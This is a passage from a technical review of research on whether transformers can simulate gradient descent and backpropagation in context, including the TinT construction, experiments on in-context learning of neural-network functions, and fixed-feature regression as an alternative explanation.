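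For linear models, *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that linear transformers with one head per layer can run several steps of preconditioned gradient descent from any starting weights. It criticises earlier constructions for covering only starting weights of zero. The starting weights of a linear model mostly affect how quickly gradient descent approaches the solution, but in deeper networks they determine whether training works.

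### Softmax attention by universal approximation

The construction above uses ReLU attention. For softmax attention, Wu and colleagues prove that four layers per gradient step are enough: an MLP, a single-head attention layer, a second MLP, and a third MLP for the projection. This number does not depend on the depth of the inner network. The theorem covers any model whose loss gradient changes at a limited rate.

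Such a small number of layers is possible because the proof does not implement the steps of backpropagation. It treats the gradient step as a function that turns one set of token vectors into another and applies a universal approximation theorem. The proof of that theorem works roughly like a lookup table:

1. The first MLP rounds every number in the token vectors to a grid.
2. The attention layer gives each token an identifier that depends on the whole rounded prompt.
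3. The second MLP maps each identifier to the correct output.

The problem is the size of the table. If inputs and labels have 20 dimensions each, a prompt with 20 examples and a query contains 820 numbers in addition to the inner network's 7,000 weights. With only ten grid values per number, there are 10^7820 possible rounded prompts. The theorem gives no bound on the width of the MLPs. Its proof does not use the considerable structure of gradient descent, which a better-designed network could exploit.

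The softmax transformer also does not meet all four conditions for backpropagation. It stores the inner weights between steps, but within a step the second MLP outputs the new weights directly, without passing an error signal through any hidden layer.

In a remark on the theorem, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same lemma could produce a transformer that represents the global minimiser of the inner network's loss without any gradient descent. They reject this route because it would prove that such a transformer exists without constructing it explicitly, and they want to show how the transformer performs each step. The same objection applies to their softmax theorem. Its proof would also work for 1,000 gradient steps in a single block, or for a different learning algorithm, as long as the result changes smoothly enough with the prompt, so it provides little information about gradient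 descent in particular. Only the ReLU theorem gives layers that correspond to the parts of the algorithm.

### Cost and other limitations

Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Deep Optimizers*, the first version of the paper, motivated the work by the high cost of training large models. If one model could train others in context, they argued, developers could obtain new models without that expense. The operation counts in the later version show that the construction does the opposite. For n examples and ℓ steps, they are:

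| Method | Operations, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Training the inner network directly | nℓNK² |
| Running the outer transformer | nℓN³K⁵/ε² |

The ratio is N²K³/ε². For N = 4, K = 50 and ε = 0.1, the outer transformer needs about 200 million times as many operations. The formula corresponds to n tokens, about Nℓ layers, K/ε² heads per layer and matrices with (NK²)² entries. Nearly all of these entries are zero, because a head in the forward pass reads only one inner layer's activations and one row of weights. Software that skipped the zeros would avoid most of the work, though the factor of 1/ε² from the number of heads would remain.

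Wu and colleagues list this requirement among six limitations. The others include the departures from the standard transformer, the lack of explicit weights for the softmax version, and the width of the token vectors. They consider the width reasonable, since the transformer has to hold all the weights of the inner network, but expect that a more efficient construction could reduce it. The looped program supports that expectation because it spreads a single copy of the weights over many tokens.

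The fifth limitation is that the inner network's depth and width must stay the same between the outer transformer's training and its use. Only the distributions of the inputs and of the inner weights may change. In the construction, this is because slots and layers are laid out for one particular N and K. The width can effectively be reduced, though, if r(0) = 0. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero then has a gradient of zero and stays switched off, which is also why starting the whole network at zero is useless. An outer transformer built for 50 neurons per layer could therefore train any narrower network, provided that the prompt included the starting weights.

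The last limitation is that the transformers they trained in their experiments differ from the one in the proof. They think this does not affect their main contribution, which is to prove that such a transformer exists.

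## A transformer that fine-tunes a smaller transformer

The construction of Wu and colleagues stores all the inner network's weights in every token vector, so even a small language model as the inner network would require more than 100 million numbers per token vector. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) made a construction with a language model inside it small enough to build and run. Their design, TinT, is an outer transformer with fewer than two billion parameters, and its inner network is a pretrained transformer. In the main tests, the inner network is OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Within one forward pass, TinT continues training (fine-tunes) the inner model on the first part of a text, then applies the updated model to the rest.

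The earlier constructions approximate every part of the gradient to within some ε. TinT omits some of the gradient's terms to save parameters, and the evidence that the remaining terms are good enough is partly experimental.

### Weights in prefix tokens

A transformer with OPT-125M's matrices among its own weights could run OPT-125M with very little computation but could not train it, because those weights stay fixed during the forward pass. The inner model's weights therefore have to be in the activations, where they can be updated.

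TinT puts the smaller transformer's weights in prefix tokens, which are extra token vectors placed before the text. The text tokens read the weights through attention, much as the looped program reads its memory, but without first copying them to a workspace. Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that one inner product with 768 weights takes at least 8.7 million parameters in the outer transformer if attention copies the weights and an MLP then does the multiplication. They estimate 1.7 million if attention computes the product directly.

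OPT-125M has 12 layers and token vectors of 768 numbers. Apart from its embeddings, its weights amount to 144 matrices of 768 × 768. Putting all of these into the prefix would make the sequence very long, and the computation required for attention grows with the square of the length. Each layer of TinT therefore has its own prefix, which contains only the matrix that layer is working on. Residual connections carry updated weights to the later layers that use them.

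### One matrix, three modules

Training each inner matrix W requires three operations: multiplying an input x by W, backpropagating an error signal s through W, and updating W. TinT has a module for each operation, built from linear attention. Prefix token i stores row i of W, written wᵢ.

| Module | Attending token | Score | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Text token with x | ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ | Position i | Wx |
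| Backward | Text token with s | sᵢ | wᵢ | Wᵀs |
| Descent | Prefix token i | sᵢ of each text token | −ηx of that token | Change in wᵢ |

"Position i" stands for a vector with a 1 in entry i and zeros elsewhere. The forward module multiplies score i by this vector to put the score in entry i of the output. For example, if W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x = (5, 6), the scores are 17 and 39, and the output is 17 × (1, 0) + 39 × (0, 1) = (17, 39), which is Wx.

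If the error signal is s = (1, −1), the backward module weights the rows of W by the entries of s and adds them to get (1, 2) − (3, 4) = (−2, −2). This is Wᵀs, computed from the same prefix without a matrix transpose, which took four layers in the looped program.

In the descent module, the prefix tokens attend to the tokens of the training text. With η = 0.01, row 1 changes by −0.01 × 1 × (5, 6) and becomes (0.95, 1.94), while row 2 becomes (3.05, 4.06). With a longer training text, attention sums these changes over all its tokens. Each token counts as a training example because the inner model predicts the next token at every position.

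### Stacking and sharding

A 768 × 768 matrix would take up 768 positions if each prefix token held one row. TinT stacks four rows in each prefix token, so the matrix takes up only 192, but the token vector has to be wider, at 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers.

Stacking four rows would use only four attention heads, one for each place in the stack, and large transformers have more than four. TinT therefore also cuts every row into three parts of 256 numbers, which lets it use 4 × 3 = 12 heads. Each head computes a third of the inner product for each of 192 rows. Another step then has to add up the thirds and put the 768 sums in order.

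An ordinary linear layer could do this, but a full matrix acting on 3,072 numbers has 9.4 million entries. Almost all would be zero, since each sum needs only three of the partial results. TinT replaces the full matrix with smaller ones that act first within heads and then across heads, which have about 0.8 million parameters by the paper's formula. The same replacement works for the other linear operations in TinT. A complete forward module for one inner matrix has about 5 million parameters.

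TinT also reuses modules. It computes an inner attention layer's queries, keys and values with one forward module, using a different prefix for each. The matrices in the inner model's MLP are four times as large, so TinT divides the MLP into four smaller ones that share one set of modules.

For twelve inner layers, the total is about 1.28 billion parameters (the paper's table lists 1.2 billion), split almost equally among the forward, backward and descent modules. A second set of forward modules, to apply the updated weights to the rest of the text, would raise this to 1.7 billion. For larger inner models, the paper gives 3.4 billion parameters for OPT-350M, 10.8 billion for OPT-1.3B and 21.8 billion for OPT-2.7B, so the outer model is about eight to ten times the size of the inner one.

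### From the prediction error back to the layers

The inner model's forward pass is the easy part to simulate, because the outer transformer has the same kinds of components. It uses its own softmax attention and activation function to compute those of the inner model. For layer normalisation, which rescales a token vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it normalises only the block of 768 coordinates that contains the inner token vector.

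The backward pass starts from the loss. Let E be the matrix of token embeddings, which the inner model also uses to turn its final vector x into probabilities for the next token. The derivative of the loss with respect to x is:

∂ℓ/∂x = Eᵀ softmax(Ex) − e

Here e is the embedding of the token that actually comes next. The first term is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by the inner model's predicted probabilities, so the error signal is that average minus e. An MLP with a softmax in the middle and a linear attention layer could compute this, though the published code uses a dedicated loss module.

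TinT never updates the embedding matrix E, which contains nearly a third of OPT-125M's parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues cite evidence that keeping the embeddings fixed can make fine-tuning more stable.

### Small steps instead of derivatives

From there the error signal has to pass through layer normalisation. Write f(x) = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to f(x). The exact derivative with respect to x contains a product of three computed quantities, which would take at least two MLPs in a row. TinT moves x slightly in the direction g and measures how f changes:

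∂ℓ/∂x ≈ [f(x + εg) − f(x)]/ε

A difference like this measures how a change in the input affects the output. Backpropagation uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the output to calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which in general requires the transposed matrix of derivatives. The shortcut works for layer normalisation because its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, but it would not work for a linear layer or for attention.

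For x = (0, 3, 6), g = (1, 0, 0) and ε = 0.1, the difference approximation gives about (0.070, −0.138, 0.069), and the exact answer is (0.068, −0.136, 0.068). The exact formula printed in the paper gives (−0.340, −0.136, 0.476) because its last term isn't divided by the number of coordinates. This mistake doesn't affect TinT, which uses only the approximation. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to ε. However, a very small ε requires more numerical precision, because the two numbers being subtracted are nearly equal.

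Layer normalisation has two trainable parameters, a scale γ and an offset b. With the scale included, g is the element-wise product of γ and the incoming error signal. Updating γ would require another element-wise product, so TinT updates only b.

The same shortcut handles activation functions, whose matrix of derivatives is diagonal and therefore symmetric:

s ≈ [r(z + εg) − r(z)]/ε

In this formula, g is the derivative of the loss with respect to r(z). The outer transformer thus multiplies g by the slope r′(z) without computing the slope, using only one MLP with the activation function r.

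For smooth activation functions, the error is again proportional to ε. This construction also allows ReLUs, which the theorems of Bai and Wu exclude. With ε = 0.1 and g = −3, the formula is exact at z = 2, but at z = 0.2 it gives −2 instead of −3 because the step carries z past the kink at zero. Such errors can occur only where |z| is at most ε|g|. The theorem for ReLUs assumes that this holds for at most a fraction ρ of the D coordinates, and bounds the total error by a constant times √(ρD) times the largest entry of g. The guarantee therefore depends on the prompt, which seems a reasonable limitation given that it covers the activation function OPT-125M uses.

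### No gradient through the attention scores

The largest omission concerns the inner model's attention. At position t, an inner head computes a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ from xₜ, using the inner matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. Its output is yₜ = Σⱼ a(t,j) vⱼ, where the a(t,j) are the softmax attention weights. The exact derivative has three parts:

∂ℓ/∂xₜ = W_Qᵀ ∂ℓ/∂qₜ + W_Kᵀ ∂ℓ/∂kₜ + W_Vᵀ ∂ℓ/∂vₜ

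The first two describe how xₜ affects the loss by changing which tokens attend to which. The third describes how it affects the loss through the content that other tokens receive. TinT keeps only the third:

∂ℓ/∂xₜ ≈ W_Vᵀ Σⱼ a(j,t) ∂ℓ/∂yⱼ

The construction treats the attention weights as constants during backpropagation, so it updates W_V but not W_Q or W_K. Together, W_Q and W_K make up a sixth of the matrix weights in each inner layer. By the paper's estimate, this simplification reduces the number of parameters needed by a factor of five.

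Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the approximation is close if every head, at every position, gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to a single token. The error is then proportional to ε, with a factor that grows as the cube of the size of the inner weights. The missing term for the query shows why:

∂ℓ/∂qₜ = Σⱼ a(t,j) ⟨∂ℓ/∂yₜ, vⱼ⟩ (kⱼ − k̄ₜ),  with k̄ₜ = Σⱼ a(t,j) kⱼ

If one token gets nearly all the attention, its key is almost equal to the average key k̄ₜ, so it contributes almost nothing to the missing derivative. The other tokens contribute little because their weights are tiny. For example, if two tokens have keys 1 and −1, values 1 and −1, and ∂ℓ/∂yₜ = 1, the missing derivative is about 0.04 when one token gets 99% of the attention and 1 when each gets half.

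The theorem guarantees little for heads that spread their attention over many tokens, and such heads are common in language models. Each theorem bounds the error of a single module, so only the experiments test how the errors combine over twelve inner layers.

The remaining sum is also difficult to compute in practice because it uses a(j,t), the attention from later tokens to token t, whereas an attention layer gives token t its own weights, a(t,j). To get around this, the published design first stores all of a token's attention weights in its token vector. For 12 heads and 2,048 positions, that is 24,576 numbers, eight times the vector's width of 3,072. The parameter count therefore seems to hold only for much shorter texts or for a layer that can transpose attention weights directly, which the paper mentions as an option but ordinary attention cannot do.

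### Predicting Wikipedia text

The first test uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. TinT trains the inner model on the first 30% to 90% of each sequence and then predicts the rest. Panigrahi and colleagues compare TinT with the unchanged inner model and with explicit fine-tuning, which uses ordinary software to train the same model on the same text with exact gradients. They measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

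| Inner model | Share used for training | Unchanged | Explicit fine-tuning | TinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30% | 25.6 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2 | 50% | 24.9 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 | 70% | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| OPT-125M | 30% | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| OPT-125M | 50% | 28.8 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| OPT-125M | 70% | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| OPT-125M | 90% | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.4 |

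TinT lowers perplexity by only 0.3 to 0.7, or 1% to 3%, but explicit fine-tuning does not lower it much more. TinT achieves about two thirds of the gain from explicit fine-tuning for GPT-2 and between half and all of it for OPT-125M. This is good evidence that the omitted terms matter little, at least for brief fine-tuning on text the inner model already predicts fairly well.

The softmax in the loss was worth the extra computation. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried two simpler losses whose gradients need no softmax, and these hardly improved on the unchanged model.

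### Seven classification tasks

The second test uses seven tasks. Five involve classifying a review or phrase as positive or negative, one separates subjective from objective sentences, and one sorts news articles by topic. The model answers by choosing the most probable label word. TinT trains the inner model on 32 examples when they are given, and otherwise on the text of the question, without a label.

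Language models are often biased towards certain label words, whatever the input. A common correction, called calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability when the model's input is only the prompt's fixed wording. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, without and with calibration.

| Model | 0 examples | 32 examples | 0, calibrated | 32, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
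| OPT-125M | 68.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 62.2 |
| OPT-125M with explicit fine-tuning | 73.2 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| TinT with OPT-125M inside | 72.0 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 74.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 57.5 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

The paper reports gains over OPT-125M of 3 to 4 points without examples and 12 to 16 points with 32 examples. The table supports the first range, with gains of 3.4 and 3.5 points, but not the second. With 32 examples, the gain is 12.1 points with calibration and 25.9 without, and no two 32-example averages differ by 16 points. The abstract of the conference version, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2024), gives a range of 4 to 16 points across all the tests, which excludes the largest difference in the table.

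The 25.9-point gain overstates what the inner training achieves. Without calibration, OPT-125M does much worse with 32 examples in its prompt than with none, scoring 50.5 against 68.6. On one set of film reviews, it scores exactly 50.0 for all three random choices of examples, which suggests that it gives every review the same label. TinT's gain over OPT-125M's best score without any training is 7.8 points.

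A breakdown by training method makes this clearer. TinT can receive the 32 examples joined together in one long input, as in an ordinary prompt, or as a batch of separate inputs. It can also train on the label words alone or on all the words. Without calibration, the averages over the seven tasks are:

| Format of the examples | Training on labels | Training on all words |
|---|---|---|
| One long input | 56.7 to 59.6 | 50.6 to 51.9 |
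| Separate inputs | 68.2 to 73.2 | 68.7 to 69.0 |

The ranges come from three ways of dividing a fixed amount of training: one step on all twelve inner layers, two steps on the top six, or four on the top three (although the main text gives a maximum of three steps). When the inner model trains on all words, its scores are close to those of the unchanged OPT-125M, about 50.5 for the long input and about 68.6 for separate inputs. With separate inputs, the inner model apparently answers the question without the other examples in view. So most of the difference between 50.5 and 76.4 comes from not giving a small model a long prompt that hurts its performance. In the format that resembles ordinary in-context learning, the best setting gains 9 points but remains well below the score with no examples.

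No single setting reaches the headline figure of 76.4. The best one, four steps on the top three layers with separate inputs and training on labels, averages 73.2. The headline figure seems to combine the best settings for each task, and perhaps for each random choice of examples. Explicit fine-tuning also had its learning rate tuned, so comparing TinT with it is fairer than comparing TinT with the unchanged models, which have nothing to tune. TinT's lead of 1.8 points over explicit fine-tuning is smaller than explicit fine-tuning's standard deviation of 2.7 over three draws of examples, so it isn't evidence that the approximate gradient is better than the exact one.

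OPT-1.3B is about as large as TinT, and Panigrahi and colleagues take the two models' similar scores as a hint that pretrained models could benefit from this kind of internal training. But the similarity depends on calibration. With 32 examples, TinT scores 1.1 points higher than OPT-1.3B before calibration and 5.9 points lower after it. Without examples, OPT-1.3B scores 11 points below the much smaller OPT-125M before calibration and 5 points above it afterwards, so the uncalibrated scores probably reflect a preference for certain label words more than ability.

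### Differences from an ordinary language model

TinT meets all four conditions for backpropagation inside a forward pass, if we accept error signals that skip the attention scores. It is the first construction in this report whose inner network is a real language model, but its outer transformer differs from a standard language model in several ways.

In TinT, the text tokens read the weights in the prefix, and the prefix tokens then collect error signals from the text. With a single copy of the weights, the causal mask of ordinary language models would allow only one of these two steps. The backward pass through the inner attention also needs to carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. TinT therefore lets the training part of the sequence attend in both directions, as some other published language models do with the beginning of their input.

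The modules for inner weights use linear attention. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that softmax attention could replace it, with twice as many heads and one extra token. The extra token makes softmax nearly linear by dominating the denominator, the same method the looped program uses for multiplication, and the additional heads subtract the unwanted constant. They keep linear attention in TinT because the small errors from this replacement would build up from layer to layer.

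Giving each layer a separate prefix is a substantial change from a standard transformer, which receives its whole input at the bottom and computes everything in later layers from that input and its fixed weights. TinT's 192 prefix tokens have room for only one inner matrix at a time, so the other 143 matrices have to enter at later layers.

Panigrahi and colleagues set TinT's outer weights by hand, module by module, instead of training them, and took the inner weights from OPT-125M, which Meta had already trained. The experiments therefore show that the design works when someone builds it, including the parts that the theorems don't cover. They don't measure what happens inside a model that learned from text, and Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their insights into existing pretrained models are limited. To develop something like TinT through training, a language model would have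 to learn a second, smaller language model, a way to supply that model's weights as activations, and the modules that train it, all from predicting the next token.

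## Transformers trained on prompts generated by neural networks

Training is most likely to produce an inner backpropagation circuit when each prompt's labels come from a neural network, because an outer transformer should then predict well if it trains an inner network of the same shape as the one that produced the labels. Two groups have trained transformers on such prompts and compared them with networks trained directly on each prompt's examples.

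### Two-layer networks

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, a new two-layer ReLU network with 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and random weights generates the examples in each prompt. The outer transformer has 12 layers and token vectors of 256 numbers, and was trained on 32 million prompts. The baseline is a two-layer network of the same shape as the one that generated the examples, trained on the prompt's examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. With 100 examples, the transformer and the baseline both have a squared error of 0.17, on a scale where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

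An error of 0.17 is not very low for this task. The best linear fit to such a network, including a constant term, has an error of ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18. Fitting it by least squares to only 100 examples would give an error of roughly 0.23, so the transformer must have learned some of the network's nonlinearity, but not much.

A method that never changes a hidden layer could learn that much. It would use ridge regression to fit coefficients to the examples for 231 fixed features: a constant, the 20 inputs, and their 210 squares and products. These features can represent about 98% of a typical random network of this kind. The table compares this method with the two reported results. It also includes a second test, in which the same transformer, trained only on ReLU networks, had to predict linear functions. The last column was calculated with a standard approximation for ridge regression, using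 penalties suited to these random networks, rather than measured in an experiment.

| Labels from | Examples | Transformer | Network trained with Adam | Fixed features (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Linear functions | 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Linear functions | 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Linear functions | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Fixed features explain the transformer's results about as well as gradient descent does. They would also fit into a token vector of 256 numbers, which is too small to hold the inner network's 2,100 weights.

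This agreement is expected because a sum of many random neurons is close to a Gaussian process, a kind of random function for which the best possible prediction is a ridge regression on fixed features. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so prompts from wide random networks push the transformer towards that regression. This setting is therefore less likely than it seems to produce inner backpropagation.

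### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues ran similar experiments with networks of 3, 4 and 6 layers, using transformers with either ReLU or softmax attention. The inputs again had 20 dimensions, but they came from a cluster centred on −2 in every coordinate. Prompts had 50 examples in training and up to 75 in testing. In some tests, they drew 10%, 30% or 50% of the inputs from a second cluster centred on +2. In others, they shifted the average of the inner weights from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5.

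The baseline networks have 200 neurons per hidden layer and train on the prompt's examples for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Wu and colleagues use the epoch with the best test score, which favours the baseline. They report that the transformers match the baselines throughout on R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. R² falls as the inputs move away from the training cluster. With softmax attention, it also falls for prompts of more than 50 examples, which they attribute to GPT-2's position encoding.

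The inputs may make these scores easy to reach. In a wide ReLU network, inputs so far from the origin give similar labels, and the average label within a prompt accounts for about 85% of the mean squared label when the network has three layers and 89% when it has six. The description of R² does not specify whether it compares labels within a prompt or across prompts. If it compares them across prompts, a transformer that only averaged the labels would score between about 0.85 and 0.89. In one experiment, which varied the transformer's depth, the scores were between about 0.82 and 0.91.

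In that experiment, transformers did better with more layers, from 4 up to 10. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that deeper transformers perform more gradient steps. But their construction needs 2N + 4 layers per step, which is 10 for a three-layer inner network. Even the shorter version, with 2N + 1 standard layers, needs 10 layers to take one step and apply the result to the query, so the improvement from 4 to 8 layers must have another cause.

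The operation counts are also evidence that the transformer does not simulate the baseline's training. For a six-layer network, the transformer used 3.3 billion operations and direct training used 7.6 billion. Wu and colleagues present this as an encouraging sign of efficiency. By their own formulas, however, simulating gradient descent takes far more operations than running it, so the transformer cannot be simulating the baseline's 100 epochs. It might take far fewer steps or use a different algorithm. The comparison also omits the operations used to train the transformer. At this rate of saving, it would take roughly 70 million further prompts to offset them.

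Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained transformer differs from their construction, but they say the experiments confirm that a transformer can simulate gradient descent on N-layer networks. The experiments cannot confirm this because they measured only predictions.

### Similar predictions from different algorithms

The outer transformer's training loss is lowest for the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all possible inner networks, weighted by how probable each is given the examples. Yet transformers trained on prompts generated by two-layer networks resemble gradient descent. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) hypothesizes that gradient descent may be the best approximation to the Bayesian prediction that a transformer of limited capacity can compute. As evidence, it cites work showing that, for many architectures, networks trained by gradient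 descent make predictions close to the Bayesian ones.

That evidence also supports a simpler explanation. If gradient descent and Bayesian prediction give similar answers, a transformer that approximates the Bayesian answer by any method will look as if it runs gradient descent. The same problem arose for linear regression, where Fu and colleagues had to compare layer-by-layer progress because gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same solution.

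### Regression on fixed features

The 2025 theory in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* makes fixed features a serious general alternative to inner backpropagation. It covers a broad class of functions that includes two-layer sigmoid networks. Each feature is a smoothed step:

φᵢ(x) = φ(τ(⟨ωᵢ, x⟩/‖ωᵢ‖ − tᵢ))

This is a hidden neuron whose direction ωᵢ and threshold tᵢ are part of the outer transformer's weights, and τ sets how steep the step is. One set of such neurons can provably approximate every function in the class, with only the output coefficients changing from prompt to prompt. The coefficients' absolute values have a small sum, so the transformer can find them with the Lasso, a form of least squares that penalises that sum. The transformer's layers run an iterative method for the Lasso. As in the earlier sine-wave experiment, only the readout V(2) depends on the prompt, so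 no error signal has to pass through the hidden layer.

With n examples, m features and L layers, the squared prediction error is at most about

√(1/n) + m/L + (log C)/m

up to constants and logarithms. Here C is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to a chosen accuracy. More features reduce the last term but require more layers to fit the coefficients. If all constants were 1, reducing each term to 0.1 would take 100 examples, 10 log C features and 100 log C layers.

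The Lasso is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. The constructions that simulate gradient descent on a hidden layer can guarantee only what gradient descent achieves, and gradient descent can get stuck. Fixed features therefore give the stronger guarantee on predictions, even when a neural network generated the labels.

Some part of the transformer has to compute the features. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that, for nonlinear targets, linear attention alone cannot beat linear least squares, however many layers it has. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) show a similar limit in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* When labels depend on a single direction in the input, linear attention learns only the linear part of the function, and the rest acts like noise. Feed-forward layers remove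 this limit by computing products of inputs, and attention then runs gradient descent on their coefficients. The size of the token vectors limits how many features a single block can supply, but several blocks can build up more complex ones.

The features can also depend on the query. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that measures each input relative to the query, gives nearby examples more weight, and forms products of the coordinates. Attention layers then fit a local polynomial by gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, with no hidden layer to train.

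Titles in this literature can mislead. *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) uses the term "in-context feature learning", but the model's MLP learns a feature map common to all tasks before it receives the prompt. The prompt determines only a linear function of those features.

### Features learned from the prompt

Other work lets the features depend on the prompt. Most of it studies single-index models, y = g(⟨β, x⟩), in which the direction β changes from prompt to prompt. In some papers, g changes as well. A single-index model is a network with one hidden neuron, which has incoming weights β and activation function g, so finding β from the examples amounts to learning V(1).

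The transformer in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) does only part of this. The directions β all lie in an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, with r much smaller than d. An MLP learns this subspace in pretraining, and linear attention then fits coefficients to the resulting features, so the number of examples needed depends on r rather than d. But this number still grows as r to a power proportional to the degree of g, much as it would for regression on fixed features in r dimensions.

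*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) proves a better result for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes tokens in order and uses a gate to weight each one's contribution. The gate multiplies each label by a nonlinear function of that label. This helps when, for example, y = g(z) = z³ − 3z and z = ⟨β, x⟩ has a standard normal distribution. The average of z·y is then 3 − 3 = 0, so averaging the products of labels and inputs gives no information about β. The average of z·y³ is 324, so averaging the inputs multiplied by the cubed labels gives 324β. Mamba's gate uses a different function from the cube but has the same effect. Because g is the same in every prompt, an MLP trained in advance can then apply the right function to the result.

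Oh and colleagues report that Nishikawa and colleagues had earlier found a similar ability in softmax transformers, where softmax transforms the labels. For both architectures, the number of examples needed grows as r to a power that depends on the generative exponent of g. For polynomials, the generative exponent is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise, whatever the degree. The theorem for Mamba requires about r raised to three times the generative exponent, which is r³ examples in the case above. Fixed features are also expected to need r³ examples for a polynomial of degree three, so the proven advantage begins at higher degrees.

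None of these models computes a gradient for the hidden weights from the prompt. They make no preliminary prediction, compute no error and send nothing backwards through a layer. The gradient steps in the proofs occur during pretraining. The models are loosely connected to backpropagation because, when a network initially predicts 0, the first gradient step for its hidden layer also averages products of labels and inputs, apart from the slope of the activation function. Oh and colleagues mention that ordinary gradient training can also transform the labels nonlinearly by reusing the same data. But a model can adapt its features to the prompt without backpropagation, so evidence of such adaptation does not show that the model backpropagates.

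The experiments give only weak evidence of adaptation in trained models. A 6-layer GPT-2 and a 12-layer Mamba, trained with a cubic g and r = 8, both predicted better than kernel regression restricted to the 8 relevant coordinates. But that baseline uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Two random points in 8 dimensions are typically about 4 apart, which gives a kernel value of around 0.0003, so the baseline makes almost no use of the examples. Regression on the 120 cubic features of the 8 coordinates would be a fairer comparison.

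In *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025), backpropagation does reach the hidden layer, because an external procedure fine-tunes the MLP for each prompt. This changes the outer transformer's weights, which must stay fixed when backpropagation happens inside a forward pass.

### What depth does in trained models

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies trained in-context learners on linear regression, with a limit on how many numbers the tokens can exchange in total. It compares, for instance, eight layers that exchange one number each with a single layer that exchanges eight. If the regression weights come from a Gaussian distribution, depth doesn't help, because the result of one measurement does not affect which measurement is best to make next.

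Depth does help when the weights have a tree structure, in which the sign of one coordinate determines which coordinate matters next. To test whether the trained model follows the tree, Raj and Reddy recorded the attention keys for one task and inserted them into the forward pass for another. Error rose most when the two tasks diverged early in the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. The early layers thus determine what the later ones measure, and the MLPs do the routing. Extra layers can therefore improve predictions without adding gradient steps. This might also explain the depth results of Wu and colleagues, although Raj and Reddy tested only linear regression.

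In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that the mechanism a transformer learns depends on its training data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the previous one. To trace the circuits, they replaced one connection at a time with its average value and measured the change in the predictions. When trained on few chains, the model identifies which chain produced the sequence and uses the transition probabilities it learned for that chain. When trained on many, it predicts from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence. With an intermediate number, it starts with the second method and switches to the first later in training. Finding backpropagation in one trained transformer would therefore not show that the same architecture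 learns it from other data.

### A decisive test

A test for inner backpropagation needs a task on which the rival algorithms predict differently. Wide random networks are a poor choice, but a network with 20 inputs and three tanh neurons would be better. Its 63 weights fit in a token vector, whereas even a cubic approximation involves 1,540 third-degree features. A few hundred examples could determine the weights but not the coefficients of all those features. In the construction of Bai and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer can take five gradient steps and make a prediction. Five steps may be too few to learn the task, so a deeper or looped transformer would make the test fairer.

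The next step is to look for the inner network's quantities in the transformer's activations. If the transformer runs backpropagation, its own weights contain the inner network's starting weights and the step size, so experimenters must first estimate these from its predictions. They can then compute what z(1), p(1), s(2), s(1) and the new weights should be for each prompt, and train probes to read them from every layer. The quantities should become readable in that order, and the order should repeat with each gradient step.

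The error signals of the first step make poor probing targets because a flexible probe could compute them itself from the example's own input and label alone. From the second step on, the signals also depend on the other examples, through the updated weights. Linear probes for these later signals would be much less likely to give false positives.

The inner weights may never appear explicitly. After one gradient step, the pre-activation of hidden neuron k for an input x changes by

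−(η/n) Σᵢ s(1)ᵢₖ ⟨xᵢ, x⟩

where s(1)ᵢₖ is the neuron's error signal for example i. Linear attention can compute this sum with the error signals as values and the inner products as scores, just as it does with prediction errors in linear regression. A transformer could thus backpropagate through a hidden layer without storing V(1) in any token. It would fail the strict condition on stored weights, but in substance it would still run backpropagation. The error signals are therefore a better target than the weights.

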